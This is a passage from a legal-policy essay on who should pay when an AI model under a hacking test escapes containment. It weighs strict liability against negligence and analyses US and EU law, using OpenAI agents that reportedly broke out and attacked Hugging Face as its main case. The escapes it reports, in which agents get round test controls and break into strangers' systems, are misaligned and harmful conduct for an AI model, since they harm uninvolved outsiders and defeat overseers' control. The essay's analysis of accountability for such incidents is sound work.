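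Calabresi later suggested, in an article with Jon Hirschoff, that the loss should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them and to act on that comparison. This is an argument for strict liability, because a tester knows far more about its model and its containment than a judge does. Suppose a tester's engineers know of a $50,000 monitoring tool that would cut the remaining chance of an escape from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $100,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the tester buys the tool because doing so saves money. Under negligence, the tester gains nothing by buying it if no outsider has heard of it, since nobody will accuse the tester of lacking it. Outsiders probably lack much of the knowledge that testers have about containing AI models.

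### How often to test

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished how carefully people do something from how often they do it. He showed that both rules lead people to take due care, provided that courts set the standard of care correctly. But only strict liability makes them consider, when deciding how often to act, the harm that due care doesn't prevent. Under negligence, a careful person pays nothing for accidents and so has no financial reason to consider that harm.

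Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury hold him liable for choosing it. Under strict liability, he would have to weigh the extra risk against the view when choosing his route.

In the invented example, a tester that skips the extra containment expects to pay $1 million under either rule, which is 5% of $20 million. If it buys the containment, it pays $0.3 million under negligence, because it owes nothing for an escape. Under strict liability it expects to pay $0.5 million, which is $0.3 million for the containment plus $0.2 million for the escapes that still happen. Buying the containment is cheaper under both rules, so both lead the tester to take care.

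Now suppose the test is worth $0.4 million to the tester. The tester would run it under negligence, coming out $0.1 million ahead, but not under strict liability, where it would lose $0.1 million. If nobody else benefits, strict liability leads to the right decision, because the test would cost $0.5 million in containment and expected harm and produce only $0.4 million of value.

The same thing happens when a tester decides how many times to repeat a test. If the first run in a year is worth $0.9 million to it, the second $0.6 million and the third $0.4 million, it will do three runs under negligence and two under strict liability.

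Shavell also found that no liability rule gives everyone the right incentives when victims' behaviour matters too. If outsiders know that a tester will pay for any loss, they have less reason to fix their own security weaknesses. This is probably a minor problem for test escapes, since companies have to defend themselves against criminals anyway and criminals rarely pay compensation.

### When the public benefits too

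Suppose the test is also worth $0.5 million to the public as an early warning. The total benefit is now $0.9 million and the total cost is still $0.5 million, so the test should go ahead. But under strict liability, the tester still compares only its own $0.4 million benefit with the $0.5 million cost and cancels the test, which loses a net benefit of $0.4 million.

Let b be the test's value to the tester, e its value to everyone else, c the cost of due care and h the expected harm that remains despite that care. The test is worth running if b + e is greater than c + h. The tester runs it under negligence if b is greater than c, and under strict liability if b is greater than c + h. With c at $0.3 million and h at $0.2 million, the results for four tests are as follows.

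| Value to the tester | Value to the public | Worth running? | Runs under negligence? | Runs under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million | nothing | no | yes | no |
| $0.4 million | $0.5 million | yes | yes | no |
| $0.2 million | $0.5 million | yes | no | no |
| $0.8 million | nothing | yes | yes | yes |

A negligence rule gives each test a hidden subsidy of $0.2 million, paid by the outsiders who are harmed by escapes and not compensated. The subsidy is the same whether the test is pointless or valuable. A test worth only $0.2 million to the tester still doesn't happen, even though the public would gain from it.

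There are two ways to fix strict liability in the case where it fails. The first is for the public to pay the tester. A payment of $0.1 million lets the tester break even, and slightly more gives it a reason to run the test. The public gains as long as it pays less than the $0.5 million the test is worth to it, and outsiders still get full compensation for an escape.

The other fix is a legal duty to run the test. The tester then loses $0.1 million on the test, but treats this as a cost of developing the model. Strict liability still gives the tester a reason to buy the containment, because skipping the containment would cost another $0.5 million on average. A duty saves public money, but lawmakers have to know which tests are worth requiring. It also works badly for a non-profit, which could avoid the duty by not testing anything.

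### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks liability law may be the best tool for governing AI development, partly because courts can apply it to new technologies without new legislation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* starts with people hit by rubble from nearby blasting or bitten by a neighbour's pet tiger. The blaster and the tiger's owner have to pay even if they took reasonable precautions. US law treats both activities as abnormally dangerous, meaning that they are uncommon and remain highly risky even with reasonable care. Weil thinks developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category, though courts may not agree.

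Weil has several objections to negligence liability. The simplest, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), is that victims have to prove carelessness. This matters a lot for test escapes because the tester holds most of the evidence. In the invented example, if victims can prove carelessness in only one case in four, a careless tester expects to pay $0.25 million instead of $1 million. Containment costs $0.3 million, so the tester would skip it under negligence but buy it under strict liability.

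Weil's other complaints come from two manuscripts that Ramakrishnan discusses. Weil argues that courts applying negligence look for a missing precaution and do not question the decision to undertake a dangerous activity. Advanced models may do harmful things that current science can't predict or prevent, so there may be no precaution for a court to name. Weil also points out that victims have to show that the developer's lapse caused their injury. If a developer did too little testing, for example, victims must show that more testing would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody can trace what happened inside the model.

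Weil's argument about unpredictable behaviour is less persuasive for the escapes of 2026 than for AI in general. A break-in is a foreseeable result of a hacking test, and the causes known so far include misconfigured environments and missed warning signs. Courts can judge such mistakes without understanding how a model works internally. The argument would matter more if a model escaped from an environment that the best engineers in the field considered secure, because an outsider harmed by the escape would then probably have no negligence claim.

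### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan wants negligence to remain the main basis for suing AI developers, with some changes in favour of victims. He objects to strict liability chiefly because it makes developers pay all the costs of an activity when they receive only some of its benefits. Most of his examples concern released models. If a model is very good at teaching people to code, someone may use what they learned from it to steal from a crypto wallet. A developer that had to pay for every such theft might make its model worse at teaching everyone.

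Shavell and Weil would answer this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could design them. A general subsidy wouldn't help much, because the developer would still save money by blocking any answer that might lead to a claim. The subsidy would have to reward particular useful behaviours, and a general-purpose model has a vast number of them. This seems right for chatbots, but the problem is much easier for tests. A test has a date, a budget and a written result, so a government institute could pay for one as it does for other research it commissions.

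But he is right that courts have to choose a rule before anyone offers the money. Without a payment or a duty to test, strict liability can do more damage than negligence. Among tests worth $0.4 million to the tester, running one with no public benefit wastes $0.1 million, while cancelling one with a public benefit of $0.5 million wastes $0.4 million. If more than one in five of these tests has that public benefit, negligence gives better results overall.

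But this only matters for tests that are barely worth running. In the example, the choice of rule affects whether the test is run only when it is worth between $0.3 million and $0.5 million to the tester. A developer preparing to sell a new model to millions of customers probably values its main safety tests at far more than that and would run them under either rule. Strict liability is more likely to deter non-profits and university researchers. The concern about external benefits is therefore a fairly weak reason to spare large developers from strict liability, but a better reason to fund small testers.

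Ramakrishnan also argues that courts can question the decision to undertake an activity. In *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people couldn't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan expects juries to have little sympathy for a developer that releases a dangerous model and then says it couldn't have prevented the harm.

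He is probably right about extreme cases. A jury could well find it negligent to use an internet-connected machine to test a model that writes computer worms. But it is hard to imagine a jury finding a tester negligent because a well-contained test was worth $0.4 million and cost $0.5 million, including the remaining risk. The jury would need figures that only the tester has, and the tester would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the test's value. Shavell's point about how often people act therefore still holds for ordinary tests.

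Ramakrishnan cites a ruling on proving causation that Calabresi wrote as a judge. If an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. This would help many outsiders. For example, if a tester carelessly leaves an internet connection open and the model attacks a stranger over the internet, the stranger shouldn't need to explain the model's reasoning to prove that the carelessness caused the harm.

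#### Internal use and the burden of proof

Some scholars favour products liability, a set of rules, some of them strict, for people who sell or distribute defective products. Ramakrishnan is open to a strict rule of this kind for egregious behaviour by a model. But he points out that these rules don't cover a model under internal test, because it has not been sold or distributed. Weil agrees. Negligence does cover internal testing, as well as a developer that sends a model to a government for classified testing without protecting it on the way, or gives a copy to an outside tester without checking that firm's security. For test escapes, then, the practical choice is between negligence and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

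Ramakrishnan proposes a behavioural malfunction doctrine to help victims with proof. If a model clearly misbehaves, for instance by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

A test escape doesn't fit this definition perfectly, because a model in a hacking test is supposed to hack, and it is the containment that has failed. Ramakrishnan also suggests defining a malfunction as behaviour that violates the clear safety expectations of users or third parties. This works better, because people who have nothing to do with a test can reasonably expect it to stay away from their computers.

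His doctrine would reduce the difference between the two rules. Suppose juries hold every careless tester liable but, because of the doctrine, also hold careful testers liable half the time. A careful tester in the invented example then faces $0.4 million in costs, made up of $0.3 million for containment and $0.1 million in expected damages. That is halfway between the totals under negligence and strict liability, and a test worth $0.4 million just breaks even. Outsiders harmed by careful testers would be paid in half of the cases, more or less by luck, and it seems simpler to pay all of them.

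Strict liability might reduce one benefit of a negligence rule, which is that victims who have to prove carelessness have a reason to investigate what the developer did and publicise it. Ramakrishnan notes that the harm to a company's reputation may deter it more than the damages do. He doesn't think this justifies making victims do all the work of proving carelessness, and early lawsuits suggest that victims may investigate even when they don't have to. Families suing OpenAI over suicides have alleged that the company squeezed months of safety testing into a week, although they could have relied on the chatbot's behaviour alone. Evidence of serious fault can increase the damages, so victims have a reason to look for it under either rule.

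#### What he concludes

Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence suits AI development better than strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does, but that neither is enough. Liability can discourage developers from looking for risks or disclosing them, and it can't make a company pay more than it has. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate the risks of their models, with independent experts or officials checking that they do it properly. In 2024 he thought this kind of regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

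This conclusion weakens his main argument against strict liability, at least for testing. If the law requires the important tests, developers can't cancel them to avoid paying for escapes. Strict liability would then affect how carefully they ran those tests and whether they ran extra ones. His worry about external benefits would apply only to the extra tests.

He also says little about fairness between the person who causes harm and the person who suffers it, though he thinks it is central to tort law. One of his reasons is that for gigantic risks, such as a biological catastrophe, preventing the harm may matter so much more that fairness hardly counts. That is plausible, but it doesn't apply to a clinic with a $2 million repair bill. The two rules create only slightly different incentives in that case, so fairness can reasonably decide between them.

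### Ball's warning from history

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, is worried about broad liability of any kind. In *How Should AI Liability Work?* (2025), he recounts how American judges and scholars, including Calabresi, expanded liability for accidents in the mid-twentieth century, hoping that companies would compete to be safer. He thinks this failed. Vaccine makers left the market, malpractice insurance rates rose by 30% a year for a time, and towns removed diving boards from swimming pools. Lawyers pursued the richest plausible defendant, and a few victims won large sums while most won nothing.

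One of Ball's examples is the weedkiller Roundup. A jury awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper with cancer, although the US Environmental Protection Agency considered the product unlikely to cause cancer. Appeals cut the award to $21 million, but the manufacturer has paid more than $10 billion over similar claims. Ball hears the same promises about AI liability that the earlier reformers made. He suggests that negligence may be better than strict liability, but he is wary of both.

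Ball's history is a good reason to be careful about letting juries decide difficult scientific questions, but it is weaker evidence for choosing negligence over strict liability. Malpractice claims against doctors are mostly negligence claims, so the rising premiums can't show that negligence is safe. Ball also corrected his essay to say that since 1998 an influential guide for judges has favoured a test closer to negligence for defective designs. He admits that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved.

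Test escapes also lack some of the features that caused problems in the cases Ball describes. In the Roundup case, the main dispute was about what had caused the cancer. After a test escape, computer logs can usually show which model entered which system, if the tester keeps them and hands them over. Ball also regrets that courts overrode contracts in which buyers and sellers had divided the risks between them, but an outsider harmed by an escape has no contract with the tester.

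Ball's example of traditional strict liability closely resembles a model escaping from a test. If a neighbour's dog gets through the fence and damages your car, he writes, the neighbour has to pay, however well they built the fence. He says this rule had existed for centuries before the reforms he dislikes. Applying it to an escaped model would be a fairly modest step and wouldn't require developers to pay for everything people do with a chatbot.

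The vaccine example is the most relevant part of his criticism. Vaccines, like safety tests, protect people who never buy them, and manufacturers might stop making them if they had to pay for every injury. Ramakrishnan also uses vaccines to make this point. But a society can subsidize a useful activity without making injured people cover their own losses.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor who supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, thinks the norms of AI are too new for existing tort law to be reliable, according to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), which argues against him. If he is right about the norms, this is mainly a problem for negligence, because a court can't easily decide whether a tester met the usual standard of containment when there isn't one yet. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide whether the tester met such a standard.

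### What the example takes for granted

The figures for both rules depend on testers being able to pay for the harm they cause. A tester with only $5 million to lose would skip the $0.3 million containment under either rule, because a 5% chance of losing everything costs it $0.25 million on average. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability is often the worse rule when damages exceed what a company owns.

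They also assume that courts make no mistakes. Under strict liability, courts don't have to judge the tester's care, but they still have to measure the loss. If juries awarded $60 million for every $20 million of harm, a careful tester would face $0.9 million in expected costs and would cancel even a test worth $0.8 million to it. Under negligence, a careful tester has some protection against excessive awards, as long as the jury recognises that it was careful. But jurors who know that a model escaped may find it hard to believe that the containment was good enough.

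Finally, outsiders can recover their losses only if they find out who harmed them. Hugging Face couldn't say whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Suppose outsiders trace only half of all escapes to the tester, and the law lets them recover only 60% of what they lost. Even under strict liability, the tester then expects to pay $0.3 million if it skips the extra containment and a total of $0.36 million if it buys it. It will skip the containment and accept the higher risk, so the incentive to take care depends on which losses the law lets outsiders recover.

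## What a victim can recover under present law

In the United States, an outsider harmed by a test escape could sue for negligence, sue under the statutes against computer break-ins, or ask a court to apply strict liability. But negligence and strict liability developed mainly to address injuries to people and damage to property, while most of the losses from a break-in are the costs of investigation and repair. The break-in statutes cover those costs, but the victim has to show that somebody intended the break-in or knew about it.

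As of mid-November 2026, no court is known to have decided a victim's claim over a test escape, so lawyers have to argue from older cases. Several of these involve escapes of things such as gas, chemicals and foot-and-mouth disease.

### Negligence

Suppose a model under test gets into a California clinic's computers, and the clinic spends $2 million to investigate and repair the damage. To win a negligence claim, the clinic must prove that the tester owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

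A duty of care is easy to establish for physical harm. Californians generally owe ordinary care to anyone they could foreseeably injure, even without a contract, which is why a pedestrian can sue a driver. Duty is much harder to establish when the loss is only financial, and the clinic could lose its case on this point alone.

The Hugging Face case looks fairly strong on breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. OpenAI will have a chance to contest these allegations. Breaking its own policy doesn't automatically make a company negligent, since the policy may be stricter than the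 law, but jurors tend to find such evidence persuasive.

OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This would be a weak defence in a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

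The clinic also has to show that the harm was foreseeable. Bonta, California's attorney general, calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI could reply that its agents used a previously unknown software weakness, but courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a break-in is the obvious risk when a model has been told to break into things.

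The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that more incidents would make later ones easier to call foreseeable. In May, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a library of code for programmers, as Constantin recounts in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In June they reached non-public data on Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Both incidents became public only after July, so the argument will be over what OpenAI knew, or should have noticed, when they happened. A tester whose model escapes in 2027 will find it very hard to claim that it hadn't thought of the possibility.

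Evidence may be a bigger obstacle than foreseeability. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A private claimant can also demand documents, but usually only after filing a lawsuit, and it has less money than California to contest redactions. A clinic with a $2 million bill might still sue, but a small firm that lost $20,000 almost certainly wouldn't.

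California reduces a claimant's damages by the claimant's share of the fault, so if a jury found the clinic 10% at fault for leaving a server unpatched, the clinic would recover $1.8 million.

#### The defence that AB 316 removes

Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Before then, a developer could have tried to argue that its model's decision was something like the act of an independent third party, which sometimes relieves a careless defendant of liability.

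Under AB 316, a tester can't defend itself by saying that the model did it, but it keeps its other defences. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct didn't cause the loss, or that somebody else shares the responsibility. So the statute does not create strict liability, and a victim still has to prove every part of a claim. If a careful tester's model gets out through a weakness that no engineer could have found, the tester can argue that in its defence and may well win.

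AB 316 therefore helps outsiders less than some commentary suggests. It matters most when a tester has clearly been careless and tries to blame the model.

### The statutes against break-ins

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets some victims sue, usually if they have losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the break-in, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as income lost because service was interrupted. These categories closely match the costs Hugging Face had to pay.

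Intent is the main difficulty for an outsider, because the provisions they would most naturally use apply to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The best-known ruling on this concerns the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, who wrote the worm, said he had not meant to do any damage, although dealing with it cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, and he had designed the worm to get into other people's machines.

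If OpenAI wanted its models to attack a practice target and stay inside the test environment, its employees intended that attack but not the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents did target Hugging Face, but American law generally treats a computer program as a tool of the people who use it. A court therefore can't simply attribute the program's aim to the company, as it might attribute the aim of an employee who hacked a competitor to finish a job. According to the Independent Tribune, several law firms have told clients that no court has decided how to determine intent when an AI program causes the intrusion. Congress also ruled out claims under the act for negligent software design, which would make it harder to present poor containment as a violation.

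Tort law treats people as intending a result if they act knowing that it is practically certain. A claimant might use this rule against a tester that runs 300 tests, each with a 1% chance of an escape, because the chance of at least one escape is about 95%. But courts are reluctant to infer intent from statistics. The builder of a large bridge may know that some worker will probably get hurt, and nobody says the builder intended the injury. The argument would be stronger if a tester kept running an experiment after learning that its agents were already inside a particular stranger's computers.

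The federal appeals court decision of 5 August 2026 in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity doesn't settle much here. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's shopping agents had violated the act by covertly entering customers' private Amazon accounts. But those agents were working for human customers, who have at least some claim to let an assistant into their own accounts, while nobody at Hugging Face had invited OpenAI's agents. The ruling was also only a prediction about who would win. A tester could cite it as a sign that judges are wary of applying the act to AI agents, but I doubt it would help much on the question of permission.

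California's statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, is somewhat more favorable to victims. It has no $5,000 minimum, and it lets the owner of a computer or data recover what it reasonably spent to check whether an intruder had altered anything. It also covers a person who knowingly causes a computer to be accessed without permission, so a victim doesn't need to show that an OpenAI employee personally accessed the computer.

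The victim still has to show knowledge, so the difference between "ignored" and "missed" in the state's complaint matters. An engineer who saw that agents had reached the open internet and let the test continue may have known enough, while one who never looked at the alert was probably just careless. Wilful blindness falls between the two, and usually means believing that something is very likely true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A company that turned off its alarms because they kept detecting escapes would fit, but one whose staff were too busy to read the alerts probably would not.

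The federal act generally allows two years to sue and the California act three, so Hugging Face could wait until the middle of 2028 or 2029 to see what other people's lawsuits uncover before deciding whether to file its own.

### Two lawsuits that would not compensate the victims

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, seeking an injunction but no damages. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

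LASST doesn't own any of the computers involved, so it can't sue directly under the access statute. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff sue over a business practice that violates another law, but only if the plaintiff itself lost money or property. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the hack.

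This theory has support, though it sounds far-fetched. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on a similar theory, because its staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy that threatened the association's mission. Time and money spent on the lawsuit itself do not count. OpenAI will probably argue that explaining AI accidents to regulators is what a group like LASST does anyway.

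OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit". No ruling had been reported by mid-November, so it is not yet known whether a court will accept the group's standing or its account of what OpenAI knew.

LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, which the law already forbids. An injunction would add the threat of punishment for contempt, but after another escape OpenAI could still say that it hadn't known. The part of the request about unfair business practices that threaten serious public harm is more useful, because it might cover the way OpenAI runs its tests. A victory could also help victims indirectly. If a judge found that employees had knowingly caused the break-in, Hugging Face could claim for its own losses much more easily.

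California's suit, filed on 16 November, relies on the same Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine covering activities that harm or endanger a whole community. The state argues that people who depend on connected computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from "AI companies' unsafe experiments".

Yet very little in the suit would compensate victims. The state is asking for injunctions, civil penalties, the surrender of profits, and the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition. Hugging Face spent its money on repairs and paid none of it to OpenAI, so OpenAI has nothing to return to it. The penalties are $2,500 for each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which isn't much for a company of OpenAI's size. The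 total could be far larger if the court counted differently, for instance by treating every misleading statement to a customer as a violation, but the penalties would still go to public funds and not to the victims.

An injunction may help future outsiders more than damages would help past ones. But if another model escapes despite the injunction, the next victim will be in the same position as Hugging Face.

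### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability would remove the disputes about care and knowledge. American law applies it to abnormally dangerous activities, a category that derives from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case about a burst reservoir. Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes keeps it there at his peril. In 1868 the House of Lords agreed but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

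American courts took some time to accept the English rule. In 1873, a steam boiler had exploded and landed on a neighbour's property, and New York's highest court rejected the rule because it feared holding back industry. Most states eventually adopted some version of the rule. They drew on the Restatements, influential summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.

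The second Restatement, published in the 1970s, has a list of six factors that Californian courts still use:

- how high the risk of harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The third Restatement, published in 2010, reduces the test for an abnormally dangerous activity to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

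Capability testing passes the test of uncommonness quite easily, at least for now, because very few organisations do it.

It is harder to say whether care can eliminate the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic and flammable chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and cleaning it up cost nearly $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it. He reasoned that the chemical didn't corrode tank cars, so the leak was presumably due to somebody's carelessness, which negligence law could deal with.

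Outsiders can plead both negligence and strict liability, but every misconfigured environment or missed warning that helps them prove negligence also weakens their case for strict liability. It suggests that better care would have prevented the escape.

The developers' own statements support the victim's case. OpenAI has said the July attack showed that very capable agents can now get round technical controls when proper safeguards are missing, according to the Los Angeles Times. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, bases his argument on such admissions. Developers say that models are getting better at escaping from test environments and that guardrails will always be imperfect, so some risk remains however careful the tester is. He thinks the doctrine is meant for this kind of risk.

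He seems right about tests that need a live internet connection. For other tests, a tester could run the model on machines with no physical link to the outside world, much as a blaster could move to the desert. If isolating the model would nearly eliminate the risk at a reasonable cost, failing to do so is negligence, and there is less need for a special category.

Under the second Restatement, courts also weigh the value of the activity, and the public benefit of safety testing would favour the tester. The state's nuisance claim similarly requires weighing the harm against social value. California has framed this as the social value of *unsafe* testing, which is much easier for the state to outweigh than the value of testing in general.

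Even if a court accepted all of this, strict liability would cover only some kinds of harm. The second Restatement concerns harm to people, land and movable property, and the third limits strict liability to physical harm. Porcaro concedes that this keeps his case from being a "slam-dunk". He expects the doctrine to extend most easily to cyberattacks with physical effects. If a patient died because an escaped model disabled a hospital's equipment, there would be a good claim, provided that the activity qualified for strict liability. The hospital's claim for the cost of forensic investigators would be much more doubtful.

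### Financial loss and foot-and-mouth disease

Courts compensate financial losses that follow from damage to the claimant's own body or property, but usually not other financial losses, which are known as pure economic loss. In the English case *Spartan Steel* (1972), contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steelworks. The owner recovered £368 for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 it would have made from four more melts while the power was off, though that loss was also a foreseeable result of the contractors' carelessness.

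An English court has already applied the rule to a laboratory escape. In *Weller v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), the court assumed that the institute had carelessly let a virus escape and infect nearby cattle. The authorities closed the local livestock markets to stop it spreading, and a firm of auctioneers lost commission as a result. The court held that the institute owed a duty to the owners of cattle, because the virus could harm their property. The auctioneers owned nothing that the virus could damage, so their negligence claim failed. Their claim under *Rylands* also failed, because they had no interest in any land that the virus had reached.

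Widgery was worried about where liability would end. An outbreak in a farming district hurts hauliers, feed merchants, cafés near the market and almost everybody else. If the auctioneers could sue, it would be hard to explain why the cafés couldn't.

In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from Pirbright again. A public research institute and a private vaccine manufacturer, Merial, shared the site, and investigators thought the virus had probably leaked from old drains and left on the wheels of vehicles. The government paid for the animals it had to slaughter. Other farmers lost money because they couldn't move or sell their animals during the restrictions, and some sued. They had a better case than the auctioneers, since they owned livestock. In *Pride v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009) the High Court still followed *Weller* and rejected their claims, because the virus had never reached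 their animals.

British decisions don't bind American courts, but California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A well near Los Angeles leaked gas for almost four months, and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company for the lost income. The court unanimously ruled against them. The businesses had proposed limiting claims to those within five miles of the leak, but the court saw no principled reason for that line or any other. California makes an exception where a defendant's dealings were meant to affect the claimant, as when a builder's delay keeps a tenant's restaurant closed. A test escape doesn't fit that exception, because the test wasn't meant to affect outsiders.

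#### Which losses would stay with the victims

Hugging Face resembles the farmer whose cattle caught the disease. LASST alleges that the agents entered the company's own machines and left malicious files there, and the company had to rebuild what the agents had touched. But nothing physically broke, so a court that takes "physical damage" literally could treat the entire bill as financial loss.

California's cases are mixed. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), Intel sued a former employee for interfering with its computers by sending critical emails to thousands of its staff. The state's Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the messages had neither damaged the computers nor impaired their functioning. It didn't count the time staff spent reading and blocking the messages. Hugging Face could distinguish its case, because a machine does seem impaired if its owner can't safely use it until it's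 wiped and rebuilt. It would have more trouble recovering the cost of checking machines that turned out to be clean.

Courts elsewhere have sometimes allowed negligence claims for purely financial losses. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue a hospital group after thieves stole their data and used it to file false tax returns. But the hospital group had collected the data and had a duty to look after it, whereas a tester has never promised to look after anything belonging to a stranger.

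Hugging Face's customers are in a weaker position. Most of them, like the auctioneers, have lost time or income without damage to anything they own. One user might spend ten minutes replacing an access token, while a start-up might lose income because the platform is unavailable and it misses a deadline. Customers whose data the agents reached are slightly better off, since the data is arguably theirs and California's access statute protects owners of data as well as owners of machines. If nobody misuses the data, however, they may have no loss to claim for. The US Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm alone doesn't entitle people to damages in federal court.

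An invented escape at a hosting company gives a sense of the amounts.

| Loss | Amount | Likely result in negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that the agents physically wrecked | $0.1 million | recoverable |
| Investigation and rebuilding of software | $1.4 million | uncertain |
| The host's income while it was offline | $0.5 million | uncertain, except where wrecked hardware caused it |
| Customers' time spent replacing tokens | $1 million | not recoverable |
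| Sales lost by firms that relied on the host | $2 million | not recoverable |

Of the $5 million in total harm, a negligent tester would probably pay no more than $2 million, or 40%, and might pay as little as $0.1 million. This leaves victims with uncompensated losses and weakens the tester's incentive to take care.

The rule has a reasonable defence, which applies well to the last row of the table but not to the bill for investigation and rebuilding. If every firm that depended on a damaged platform could sue, one careless act could bankrupt almost anyone, and courts would spend years sorting out thousands of small claims. Some of the lost sales also go to competitors, so the loss to society is smaller than the sum of the claims. The bill for investigation and rebuilding, however, has one claimant and a definite amount, and no competitor gains from it, so courts could allow that claim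 without having to allow the rest.

The Independent Tribune notes that the hacked company could also be a defendant, and its customers may sue it instead of the tester. California's privacy law lets consumers claim at least $100 each, without proof of loss, from many businesses whose poor security allowed a thief to take certain kinds of personal information. If 20,000 people qualified, a hosting company could owe $2 million on top of its repair bill, and would then have to try to recover the money from the tester.

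### European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive would help victims very little after a test escape. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and makes the manufacturer strictly liable if a defect causes harm. But a manufacturer is not liable if it shows that it never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI's unreleased prototype seems to be a clear example of such a product.

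The directive would not cover Hugging Face's losses in any case, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, but not for pure economic loss or for property or data used only for professional purposes. A clinic would have to rely on its own country's ordinary liability law, which varies a good deal from one country to another. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

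The EU's AI Act deals with liability for tests in two places. It requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. Companies in a sandbox that follow the agreed plan in good faith are protected from administrative fines but remain liable for damage to third parties. Companies are also liable for damage caused by tests in real-world conditions, such as trying a medical system in a hospital before its release. In both cases the act refers to existing EU and national liability law and does not create a new right to compensation.

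Most dangerous capability tests are neither part of a regulatory sandbox nor real-world testing under the EU's AI Act. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement, unlike the technical "sandbox" from which OpenAI's models escaped, and a closed hacking test isn't meant to take place in real-world conditions, even if it ends up there. The act largely exempts research and testing before release, so a European outsider has to rely on national law. The EU's treatment of regulatory sandboxes is still a sensible precedent, because lawmakers waived fines to encourage companies to experiment but preserved victims' claims.

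### Proposals to change American law

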